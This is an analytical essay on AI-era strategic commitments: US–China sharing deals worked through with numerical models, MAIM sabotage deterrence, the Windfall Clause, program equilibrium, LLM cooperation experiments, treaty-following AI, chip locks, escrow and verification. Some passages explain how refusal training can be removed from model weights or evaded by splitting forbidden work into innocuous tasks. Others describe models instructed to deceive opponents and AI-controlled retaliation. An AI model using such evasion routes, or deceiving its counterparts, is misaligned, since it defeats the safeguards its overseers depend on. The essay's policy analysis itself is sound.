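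A better version of the objection is that once the United States had shown it could bind itself, adversaries might demand that it also promise to give up other things, such as support for its allies. Patell and Guest list this as an unsolved problem and suggest developing commitments that apply only to reasonable demands like sovereignty. A ban on AI-enabled first strikes, meaning attacks designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation, would be fairly specific. It would protect China from an attempt to disarm it while leaving the United States free to defend Taiwan or Japan. China might find such a ban much less reassuring than a promise to stay out of its disputes altogether.

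## Sharing deals made before anyone is ahead

A promise of restraint reassures a rival that already expects to lose. While both sides still have a chance of winning, they could make a broader bargain and agree to share whatever the winner gains. The deal would insure each side against defeat, but they would have to make it before knowing which of them will lose.

### What uncertainty is worth

Forethought works through such a bargain between the United States and China. Each starts with 10 units of resources. Without a deal, each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which would give the winner 10,000 units and leave the loser with 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

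On average, the gamble gives each state 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the deal. But Forethought assumes that states care about orders of magnitude, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The value of r units is therefore log₁₀ r. Winning is worth 4, losing is worth 0, and an even chance of each is worth 2. A guaranteed 100 units is also worth 2, so either state would prefer any certain share above 100 units to the gamble, and the deal offers fifty times that amount.

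A state with a probability p of winning needs at least 10^(4p) units before it will give up its gamble. As the odds become more lopsided, the leader asks for more and there is less to bargain over:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other state would accept | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,980 | 2.5 | 6,020 |
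| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,690 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 880 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | none |

An even split suits both states only while each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. If the leader's chance rises above that range, it will insist on more than half, and once it is certain to win, it has no reason to share.

Forethought argues that waiting shrinks the gains on average, even if one state is already ahead. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and the two states divide the gains from a deal equally. Today the United States would get about 5,790 units and China about 4,210. Suppose they instead wait for news that is equally likely to move the American odds to 65% or 95%. The United States would then get about 5,190 or 8,150, and China about 4,810 or 1,850. On the logarithmic scale, waiting is as good for the United States as a guaranteed 6,500, which is more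 than it would get today, so it has a reason to hold out. For China, waiting is only as good as a guaranteed 2,980. China could offer the United States 6,700 today and keep 3,300, and both would do better than by waiting.

This argument uses the Coase theorem, so it faces the same problem that Acemoglu found in applying the theorem to politics. China can pay the United States to sign a deal early, but the deal still depends on the United States honouring it later.

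The two states also need roughly similar views of the odds. If each privately believed it had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 units and no split could satisfy both. A deal is still possible with milder overconfidence. If each put its chance at 80%, each would accept anything above about 1,585 units.

### States that want all of it

The case for the deal depends heavily on the logarithmic scale. For a state that valued every unit equally, the gamble at even odds would be worth 5,000.5 units, so it would gain nothing by sharing. It might still prefer to share if the contest would destroy resources. If a war for dominance destroyed a fifth of them, the winner would get 8,000 units and the gamble would be worth only about 4,000.

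Some governments may want dominance for its own sake. Suppose two states each value dominance as much as another tenfold increase in resources, so that winning scores 5 instead of 4. An even split then suits both only while each has a 26% to 74% chance of winning. If they care only about finishing ahead, an even split is a draw, which is no better than an even chance of victory.

It is unclear which description fits real governments. A government that mainly wants security and prosperity for its people would probably gain little from the second 5,000 units. A movement that wants to spread its values as widely as possible might care about every unit, and Forethought notes that impartial moral aims can work this way too. Idealists could therefore be harder to satisfy with half of the total than leaders who only want security and prosperity.

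### When the deal would break

Forethought's numbers can be used to calculate when a state would gain by breaking the deal after signing it, though Forethought does not do this itself. A state's 5,000 units are worth 3.7 on the logarithmic scale. Trying to grab the rest gets the state 4 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so it gains by trying only if its chance of success is above about 92%.

This is encouraging, because a moderate lead would not tempt such a state to cheat. But a state with a DSA would be nearly certain to succeed, so the deal would fail in the very case it was meant to cover. The 92% figure also assumes that a failed grab costs the state almost everything. If the rival could punish failure only lightly, much worse odds would be tempting:

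| What the state keeps if its grab fails | Chance of success that makes the grab worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 92% |
| 100 units | 85% |
| 1,000 units | 70% |
| 2,500 units | 50% |
| 5,000 units (no punishment) | any chance at all |

So the deal can last only if neither side becomes too likely to win by cheating and each can badly hurt the other for trying.

### Growing in step

Forethought suggests that the two states could keep this balance by growing in proportion to each other. If one grew faster than agreed, the other would retaliate, perhaps by cutting off supplies or disabling some of its rival's computing power. The response to a small breach would also be small, which is easier to believe than a threat of war over every violation. As with other repeated dealings, this works only if neither side can win in a single move.

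Suppose two states agree to double their capabilities every year, and one secretly doubles its own every six months. After a year it is twice as strong as its rival, and after two years it is four times as strong. If the cheating state needs a fourfold advantage to win, annual inspectors would discover the cheating with a year to spare. If AI made everything twelve times faster, the state would have its fourfold advantage in two months, and annual inspectors would come too late. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear weapons relied on satellites and inspections to monitor forces that took years to build. The parties to an AI agreement might have to detect and answer a violation within weeks.

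*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how good detection has to be to deter cheating on an agreement to hold back AI. A country that advances in secret has to avoid discovery until its rival can no longer respond. If that takes 12 months, an average of only 0.032 discoveries a month is enough to deter cheating in the model, which amounts to a 32% chance of catching the cheat in time. A country may therefore stay honest even if it would probably get away with cheating.

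The same figure is much worse for the potential victim, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, inspectors would need to make about six times as many discoveries a month, and four times that many if the window shrank from 12 months to three. Even then, the model has another stable outcome in which both countries advance, so good inspections make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it.

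### Renegotiating in stages

Two governments might find it easier to share resources for twenty years than forever. Under Forethought's proposal for staged renegotiation, they would first divide only the resources they could use within about that time, and promise to negotiate again near the end. Each would lose less if it had misjudged what the resources were worth or what its successors would want.

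The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed its members to call for a review after thirty years, partly because nobody knew how valuable the continent's resources would be. No member demanded one, and in 1991 they agreed to ban mining. But mining in Antarctica was hardly profitable, and no member was about to dominate the others. A review of an AI agreement could come when one state has 95% odds of winning. That state could then insist on 63% of the remaining resources, and its rival would settle for almost nothing.

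Both states would expect this and might race for a stronger position before the talks. Forethought warns that the original deal could then unravel. A short agreement therefore gives up much of the insurance that made an early deal attractive, but it requires each state to trust the other for less time.

The first steps can also be reversible. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen suggests that China might initially halt its most advanced AI work without dismantling the programme, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word. This would preserve some of China's leverage at first. But if American AI kept improving during the halt, China's programme would fall further behind every month, and the threat to restart it would matter less.

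### Mutual vulnerability

States sometimes choose to stay vulnerable so that a rival will trust them. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences so that neither could attack and expect to escape retaliation. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew after giving six months' notice.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the sabotage plan that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, would keep AI programmes vulnerable too. The main trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs take over AI research completely. Rivals would start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks. If the state seeking dominance carried on, they might strike its data centres with missiles and eventually attack other targets. States would explain in advance which actions they would respond to, build data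 centres away from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections.

The timing differs from that of nuclear deterrence, which relies on the victim's ability to hit back afterwards. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the nuclear case in a formula. A first strike pays only if the prize is larger than:

(I + (1 − π)D)/π

Here I is the cost of the attempt, π is the chance of disarming the victim, and D is the damage from retaliation if that fails. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, a strike with a 50% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 1,020. At a 10% chance, the prize has to exceed 9,100. A state that can retaliate can therefore wait. In the same model, a state that loses the race to AGI can't retaliate, because the winner dominates it in every domain. MAIM requires states to act before a rival wins the race.

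#### Seeing a violation

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that states would know when to act. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm could matter more and would be much harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model seems to have surprised American officials in January 2025. A state might also mistake a national cloud computing project for a bid for dominance and attack needlessly. Spying would help, but a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its methods, so each side would have good reason to keep the other's spies out.

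The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting the most advanced AI development, says the plan's reasoning is circular. States would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections they might not know when to carry out the threat. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also points out that AI research becomes automated gradually. A state could take many small steps towards full automation, none of them large enough to justify an attack.

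Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most projections allow months or years between the start of an intelligence recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice if an American city lost power, while a rival might never notice that a laboratory had handed its research over to AIs. Uncertainty about whether a violation has happened therefore seems more dangerous than uncertainty about the response.

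#### Whether sabotage would work

MIRI expects sabotage to delay an AI programme without stopping it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so if an attacker corrupts the model, they can return to an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept going.

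RAND researchers, whose criticism Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well try to build superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to the state and it has a 10% chance of succeeding despite sabotage. Trying is worth 10 on average, minus the cost of the attempt, while stopping is worth nothing.

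Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the attempt would require the state to spend heavily on protecting its data centres while its rivals kept escalating. They add that MAIM only has to slow dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on proper verification. That standard is much easier to meet, which probably makes the proposal more defensible than its comparison with nuclear deterrence suggests.

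#### The danger of escalation

Cyberattacks are useful in this scheme because they give a state an option short of war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. This is a problem for Frelinger and Mueller's recommendation of resilience, because better protection leaves a worried rival with fewer mild responses.

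Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They think states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone endorses it, and that clear rules would make it less likely to end in war. They also expect that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals. Peter Wildeford (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*) and Oscar Delaney question whether one country could gain a decisive lead at all, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. If they are right, sabotage would be less necessary. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn a few months into an overwhelming lead.

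MAIM could help a sharing deal by keeping either state from getting too far ahead, but missile strikes, like nuclear threats, are badly suited to collecting payments. A limited cyberattack would be a more proportionate response to a late transfer, though it could easily start a wider conflict. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. That would be easier to monitor and leave more time to respond, but states would have to give up some of AI's benefits for longer.

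### A company's windfall

Companies could make a similar promise while great wealth is only a possibility. Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a developer would pledge to donate a share of its profits that rises as those profits grow relative to the world economy. For example, it might pledge half of any yearly profits above 1% of world output (roughly $1.2 trillion). No company has ever earned that much. One that earned $3 trillion would owe about $900 billion.

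The insurance argument is weaker for companies than for states. An investor who fears that one developer will win everything can buy shares in several, so shareholders have little need for the companies to share profits. A company might still sign a sharing deal to gain public goodwill or avoid stricter regulation. The promise is easiest to make early, when directors can tell shareholders that it will probably never cost anything.

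A court could enforce a well-written clause against an ordinary company. Courts in common-law countries such as the United States and Britain usually enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return, so a public pledge to "benefit humanity" would be hard to enforce. They have sometimes applied this rule leniently to charities. In 1927 New York's highest court made a donor's estate pay the rest of a $5,000 pledge to Allegheny College, because the college had accepted an early payment and with it a duty to name a fund after her. A developer could avoid much of the doubt by signing a contract in which a named foundation gives something in return.

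Forethought points out that common law generally doesn't let people sign over income from contracts that don't exist yet, and that nobody can put a future fortune into escrow today. But companies already sell claims on uncertain future profits whenever they issue shares. A developer could give a foundation a special class of shares that paid out only above the profit threshold. As a part-owner, the foundation would not have to ask for a gift.

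Even then, the company could escape its commitment by moving its profits into an affiliate that hadn't signed, or by persuading a friendly foundation to accept weaker terms. OpenAI replaced its cap on investors' returns when it needed more capital, although public officials were able to supervise the change. A court order for $900 billion would be hard to enforce against a company that supplied the government's own AI. The Windfall Clause is therefore most reliable for a company that becomes very rich but remains subject to the law.

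### Coalitions and joint projects

A leading state could share the gains with several partners instead of one rival. Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which makes the recipient much stronger. Giving partners money, medical technology or access to an older AI model would usually be benefit-sharing, while giving them unrestricted access to the best models, or a real vote on how to develop them, would be power-sharing. He accepts that the line is blurry, since a large enough gift of money also changes what a country can do.

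The things that are safest for the leader to share are often the least reassuring to its partners, because the leader can withdraw them. A partner with its own copy of a model can keep using it whatever the leader does, unlike one with remote access, but it might also misuse the copy or let it leak. Money and infrastructure are a partial exception. Western Europe received about $13 billion after the Second World War under the Marshall Plan, which Justen cites as a precedent. The United States could stop sending aid, but it couldn't take back a power station that was already running.

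Justen also suggests that the United States could share benefits to protect its lead, which would give it more time for safety work. It might offer China defensive AI tools if China agrees to stop dangerous research and not steal American models. Such a deal could make the race safer, but it needs power-sharing more than most deals do, because it helps create the dominance that would make American promises unreliable.

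#### When a leading partner shuts the others out

The Manhattan Project shows how a leading partner can abandon a joint effort. Britain sent scientists to the project after Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1943 to work together on the atomic bomb. The next year, the two leaders agreed to continue full cooperation after the war. In 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing most of its nuclear secrets, even with Britain. Few members of Congress knew about the wartime agreements, so the break was partly a result of secrecy rather than a calculated betrayal, but Britain still had no way to make the Americans reconsider.

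Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952. The United States restored close cooperation in 1958, the year after Britain tested a hydrogen bomb. Fear of Soviet progress also brought the two countries together, but it seems to have mattered that Britain again had something to offer. A partner shut out of a joint AI project might not have twelve years to recover, as Britain did.

In 1964, a group of mostly Western countries set up Intelsat, an international organisation to run communications satellites. The United States began with about 61% of the ownership and votes, held through an American company called Comsat. New rules that took effect in 1973 tied each member's share to its use of the system and limited any single member to 40% of the votes. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, 2025) proposes the organisation as a model for developing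 AGI.

The United States had a practical reason to accept a smaller role. An international call by satellite needs a ground station at each end, and foreign governments controlled most of the stations abroad. The leader of an AI project would need partners less, because a model trained in Texas can do useful work without help from France. Partners would have more influence if they supplied chips, energy or essential machines and kept some of the project's computing power on their own territory.

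Even within Intelsat, the United States used its advantages as the leading member. When France and West Germany wanted it to launch their Symphonie satellite, it agreed only on the condition that they not use the satellite to compete commercially with Intelsat. This helped persuade Europeans to develop their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. They could respond to American pressure because the United States did not become dominant during the years they needed to catch up in rocketry.

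Closer integration would make it harder for a leader to leave. Forethought suggests that major powers could merge some functions, as European countries gradually did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies. It also cites a proposal by Goldstein and Salib for rivals to develop the most advanced AI together. In the most ambitious version, the rivals would build an AI-controlled force to enforce their agreements. Without such a force, a joint project is safest if no member could run it alone after expelling the rest.

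### Two powers and everyone else

In Forethought's example, the United States and China divide all 10,000 units between them. Other countries have no chance of winning, so they have nothing to offer in exchange for a share. Forethought argues that two centres of power would still be better than one, because people could compare different systems and perhaps move between them. That seems right if the two powers compete for people and allies. But if they agree not to interfere in each other's half of the world, everyone else may lose the chance to get better terms from one by threatening to side with the other.

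The two powers would lose little by including other countries. If they took 4,900 units each and left 200 for the rest of the world, each would lose about as much, on the logarithmic scale, as it would from a drop of 0.2 percentage points in its chance of winning. But the other countries would be relying on a promise from two dominant powers instead of one. Their best opportunity to secure a share is before those powers sign, while both still need chipmaking equipment, military bases and political support from others.

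The nearest historical precedent may be the Treaty of Tordesillas. In 1494 Spain and Portugal divided the lands outside Europe along a line in the Atlantic, before either knew what most of those lands were. When they later disagreed about the Moluccas, spice islands in what is now Indonesia, Portugal paid Spain 350,000 ducats to settle the dispute. The division held fairly well between two neighbours that could hurt each other, although Portuguese settlers in Brazil pushed far beyond the line. Neither power consulted the people who already lived in the territories. England, France and the Netherlands never accepted the treaty, and they took land for themselves once they had the ships.

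## AI systems, hardware and escrow as enforcers

A person who promises to cooperate can later change their mind, but a computer program carries out its code. If two parties let programs decide for them, and each program can read the other's code, each party can check the other's promise before relying on it. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz set out this idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Researchers have since proposed using AI systems, chips or deposits to enforce promises that no court could enforce against a dominant state.

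### Promises written as programs

In one round of the game used earlier, each party earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A party that defects against a cooperator earns 5, and the cooperator earns nothing. If they play only once, both should defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other does.

Now suppose that each party submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe Tennenholtz's solution, a program called CliqueBot that needs only two lines:

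- If the other program's code is identical to this code, cooperate.
- Otherwise, defect.

If both parties submit CliqueBot, each earns 3. If one party submits a different program, the other's CliqueBot defects and the party that switched earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching. This is a program equilibrium, a set of programs in which no party can earn more by changing only its own.

CliqueBot is fragile, because one extra space in one copy would make both programs defect. A sturdier program cooperates only if it can prove, within a fixed length of proof, that the other program will cooperate with it. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two such programs cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each needs a proof about the other. If a short proof of mutual cooperation existed, both programs would find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic,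 turns this apparently circular reasoning into a valid proof that both programs cooperate.

Programs like these can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure alone, according to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025). This condition is a serious limit when one party is dominant. Before either side is ahead, a contest might give each an even chance of 5 or nothing. That is worth 2.5 on average, so both would submit programs that secure 3 for each. A party that can already take 5 whatever the other does has no reason to submit such a program. The parties would therefore have to install the programs before either became dominant, and the dominant party would have to be unable to switch its own program off afterwards.

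### Experiments with language models

Language models can read and write such programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated version of this game and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled nearly every word that might give a clue. Newer models would probably do better, but an error rate near 12% would be alarming in a system that had to judge a rival's intentions.

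They also had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other and revise them over ten rounds. Some copies were told to deceive their opponents, but this did not help them much. In a simulation of the repeated game where successful programs spread, the population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive ones. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, programs that simply maximised their own score came to dominate. Being able to read each other's code made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it.

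Enforcement seems to help more than transparency alone. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others. The models always defected when they played once without extra rules. Contracts that attached payments to particular actions, and mediators that made decisions for players who delegated to them, produced the most cooperation. Repeated play was much less effective when partners kept changing.

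*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of models crossed a small board by using coloured chips. On 40 of the 80 boards, the players had unequal strength. One could reach the goal alone, while the other needed at least one of its partner's chips and would otherwise score nothing. The models did poorly on these boards. Contracts they negotiated themselves could improve on ordinary trading. In one kind of contract, the game transferred the promised chips automatically, and a player that didn't have them lost all its points.

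The stronger player in this experiment could not override the rules of the game, and neither can the stronger party in many commercial transactions. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose enforcing agreed limits throughout an AI agent's dealings with a computer system, so that the parties need not trust each other's agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests connecting agents to existing arrangements such as escrow and legal contracts. These ideas could make business between AI agents much safer, but a dominant state might own the computer system or control the courts.

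*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a different experiment, in which players take turns in the powerful role. The player in that role reads a written account of how the other would behave in its place, then decides whether to split 60 units equally or keep them all. Strategies that shared with other sharers and took from exploiters did best, because receiving one equal split made up for giving about five. A player who was always in the powerful role would do better by taking everything, since keeping the whole sum is worth 4.11 on Glass's scale and sharing it is worth 3.43.

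### Ways for AI systems to commit

Real AI systems are much harder to read than a two-line program. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys how future systems might make believable promises to each other and finds a serious weakness in every method.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Systems inspect each other's code or internal workings | Modern systems are opaque, and one could set up a betrayal elsewhere before the inspection |
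| Shared arbitrator | A much more capable system judges whether a promise is sincere | It might cost more than the deals are worth |
| Chains of trust | A and C can't assess each other, but both trust B | It depends on similar designs or shared histories |
| Automatic devices | A simple machine gives a fixed response to a trigger | It is too crude for complicated deals and prone to accidents |
| Delegation | A party appoints an agent whose own aims favour keeping the deal | Others must be able to check the agent's aims |
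| Repeated dealings | Breaking one promise spoils later deals | A party can stay honest until the stakes are high enough |

An arbitrator might need to be far more capable than the systems it judged. Leskelä points out that scientists, whose brains have about 86 billion neurons, still can't fully reproduce the behaviour of a worm with 302. She also assumes that no AI system has a decisive advantage, so her methods would face a harder test against a dominant power.

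Better ways to commit could also make threats more believable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that these methods could enable extortion and brinkmanship. Leskelä is more hopeful, because both sides of a bargain have a reason to help verify it, while the target of a threat does not. She makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which work better for destructive threats than for detailed agreements. Those devices are also probably the easiest to build.

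### AI that refuses orders

A leading state could reassure others by using AI systems that refuse to help it break its promises. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for order them to break it. Human soldiers and officials can refuse illegal orders, and such agents could restore some of that protection when a ruler replaces those people with AI.

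Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi extend the idea to treaties. *Mind The Gap* (2026) explains that their "treaty-following AI" would generally obey its users but refuse actions that violated a particular treaty. Before acting, the system would use computing time to work out whether its plan was legal. *Mind The Gap* identifies a technical gap in the proposal's assumption that an AI can reach a sound legal decision this way. Even human lawyers disagree about treaties. A legal conclusion can depend on a single word, as in the Obama administration's argument that bombing Libya did not count as "hostilities".

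Patell and Guest make a similar proposal, described earlier as a signal of restraint, to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications. The United States has already promised, in the UN Charter and in the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China, to respect other countries' sovereignty. A much more ambitious version would be a foreclosure guarantee, a step taken now that makes later defection impossible or very difficult. For that, every capable American system would have to refuse every request to help threaten another country's survival.

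The strong party could get round such a rule in several ways. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse. An official could split a forbidden project into tasks that look harmless, or use the AI for ordinary research and have people turn the results into weapons. The government could also withdraw from the treaty, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and an AI that followed only treaties in force would then no longer refuse the work. Designers could make the AI follow the original text forever, but then a state would remain bound by a treaty its rival had already broken.

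Governments may not want this kind of AI. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic's models partly because it feared they might refuse to cooperate during an operation. A military would probably accept such refusals only if it were confident that its rivals' systems had the same limits.

### Limits built into chips and weapons

Rules in hardware might be harder to remove than rules in software. James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" in 2025. A tamper-resistant case would enclose an AI chip and a second processor, which would check whether each use of the chip complied with agreed rules. These rules might block very large training runs that other countries had not approved. The chip could stop working if someone broke into the case.

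Aarne and Petrie also consider how such chips could preserve a balance of power by stopping one country from getting too far ahead. This is more promising than trying to restrain a country that is already dominant, because the other countries could still respond if one of them tampered with its chips. But the technology may take several years to develop, and a state with its own chip industry could secretly make chips without the locks.

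Existing chips without locks would also be a problem, though a shrinking one. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year and every new chip had a lock, unlocked chips would make up an eighth of the total after three years. But they would still work, and better training methods could make them more useful over time.

Limits on weapons would address the danger more directly. An "active shield", an idea that Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler, is a weapon with built-in limits on its offensive use. It might fire only after detecting an attack, or switch itself off outside a certain area. The electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, but they restrain individual officers, whereas an active shield would have to restrain the whole government.

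Adversaries would need to know that the limits on a country's weapons were real, that nobody could remove them, and that unrestricted weapons made up only a small part of the arsenal. A weapon that unlocks only in response to an attack would also have to recognise one correctly. Its owner might fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. A weapon that only has to check its location avoids much of this difficulty. Patell and Guest give the example of a nuclear missile that disables itself when it enters an adversary's airspace. But that missile couldn't be used to retaliate against the adversary either, so a country probably wouldn't want to limit all its missiles this way.

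Purely defensive weapons can help an attacker by blocking retaliation, which is why the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. An agreement on active shields would have to assess what the whole arsenal could do, not just whether each weapon was defensive.

### Assets that a breach would forfeit

A strong party that can still attack might hold back if it would lose enough by attacking. In the signalling game described earlier, a deposit of 100 held in escrow by a third party was enough to deter a leader that stood to gain 100 from an attack.

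That figure assumes the leader can't get the deposit back by force. If it has a 50% chance of doing so, the deposit has to be 200 to have the same effect, and with a 90% chance it has to be 1,000. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might be almost certain to recover the deposit. Patell and Guest reply that the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed the attack, so the leader would have to strike both its rival and the holder at once.

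The holder also can't simply return the deposit on a fixed date, because the leader could wait until then and attack the next day. One solution is to deposit something the leader can keep using. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

Chips also help with the power shift problem, because a deposit of a fixed share of the country's computing power would grow with its AI industry. But the country has to keep adding to the deposit to hold that share fixed. Suppose the United States keeps half its computing power abroad, then doubles what it has at home every year and adds nothing to the deposit. After three years, only a ninth would be abroad.

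The host would need to be trustworthy as well. It might demand money to leave the chips alone, or try to steal the models running on them. As host, China would have a strong reason to punish a breach but would also be strongly tempted to invent one. A small neutral country would be less tempted but easier for the United States to intimidate. Spreading the chips among several hosts might reduce both risks, since no single host could do decisive damage and the leader would have to attack more places.

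The punishment could also be automatic. Under Patell and Guest's proposal for "automatic degradation", evidence of an American first strike would lock or destroy important American assets, perhaps by cutting the power to military data centres. Forethought similarly imagines AI systems that would damage their own side if it broke a sharing deal. It also suggests that each side could put an AI in charge of retaliation, with instructions to respond even when its leaders would rather not. The AI could match its response to the size of the breach, so it might deal with a small breach, such as a missed payment, better than a nuclear threat would. But putting an AI in charge only removes doubts about the weak party's willingness to retaliate, and the weak party would still need the means to do it.

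Automatic punishment is dangerous if the trigger is unreliable. A detector with a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each day would have about a 31% chance of at least one false alarm over ten years. An adversary might also fake evidence of an attack to disable American defences. Requiring human approval would reduce these risks but give the strong party someone to threaten or persuade.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a useful precedent for automatic enforcement. If a participant complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions on Iran would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions. Although the procedure was meant to be automatic, it still depended on powerful states to apply it. It also punished only the weaker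 side, with no penalty for the United States, which had left the agreement in 2018.

### An enforcer built together

Two states could instead build an enforcer that neither controls. Forethought imagines the United States and China creating an impartial military force, run by AI systems bound to uphold their agreement. States have given up control of force before, as the American states did when they formed a federal government. A world police force run by people would be far more worrying, because whoever captured it could rule everyone. Forethought thinks AI could avoid this problem, because the two sides would design its motives together and could in principle make them easy to verify and tamper-proof.

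The enforcer would have to be strong enough to outmatch the strong party with the weak party's help. If the strong party had 100 units of military force, the weak party had 40, and forces simply added up, the enforcer would need more than 60. If the strong party then doubled its forces, the enforcer would need more than 160. The agreement would therefore have to limit national forces or let the enforcer grow with them. A state that was already far ahead would have little reason to accept either condition, so the two sides would have to reach the agreement before one of them got far ahead.

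The states would also have to decide what the enforcer should do in situations they did not foresee when they wrote the treaty. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell found in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) that if an AI's owners disagree about what will happen, the most efficient AI gives more weight over time to the owner whose predictions turn out to be right. Suppose two states start with equal weight, and one thinks an event is 80% likely while the other thinks it is 20% likely. If the event happens, the AI should give the first state's interests 80% of the weight from then on. This is in effect a bet, which both states would accept in advance because each expects to be right.

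The state that lost the bet would want to leave the arrangement, so a jointly owned AI could create the same kind of power shift it was meant to control. The owners could fix their weights permanently and give up the gains from betting. That seems wise for an AI that controls weapons, because neither state would have to worry that the enforcer was gradually coming to favor the other.

A joint enforcer would also leave both states depending on the AI. If its goals were slightly wrong, or if one state's engineers had secretly made it loyal to their state, a state harmed by this might not have enough force left to correct it. Each state would want a way to shut it down, but if either could do so alone, the strong state could turn the enforcer off. Requiring both to agree would prevent this, but the weak state could then keep a faulty enforcer running because it liked the results.

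### Proving that nothing is hidden

All these proposals depend on verification. A rival has to know that the chips have working locks, that the AI systems will refuse, and that the leader has no other systems without these limits. Forethought accepts that self-commitment devices don't remove the problem of seeing what the other side is doing. Each side would still have to check that the other's device worked as intended.

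In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic about checking large AI projects. They describe six largely independent methods, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices, and programmes for whistleblowers. Using several together would help, because a cheat would have to evade them all. If each of three independent methods had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, the cheat would escape all three only 12.5% of the time. But some of the technology does not exist yet, and nobody has tested the rest against a determined state.

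Checking what a known AI system would do is harder than checking how many chips it uses. Inspectors could test the system thoroughly and still miss the one request it would handle differently. The developer could also retrain it the next day. The state being inspected would therefore have to allow repeated checks, while worrying that inspectors might learn how to build a better system of their own.

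Proving that no secret system exists is the hardest part. Ben Harack and colleagues point out that negative claims about AI are difficult to verify in general. A state can show inspectors its known data centres, but this doesn't prove that it has no others. Iraq faced this problem before the 2003 invasion, when it had no weapons of mass destruction left but could not convince the United States of that.

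Counting chips would help, but small errors could matter. If a country had ten million AI chips and inspectors could not account for 1% of them, 100,000 would be missing, about as many as xAI's Colossus data centre had when it opened in 2024. Better methods would also make a secret project easier to hide. If they kept tripling the productivity of computing power each year, a project that needed 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years. Such a project might not be dangerous by then, because the leading systems would have improved too, but inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller sites to rule it out.

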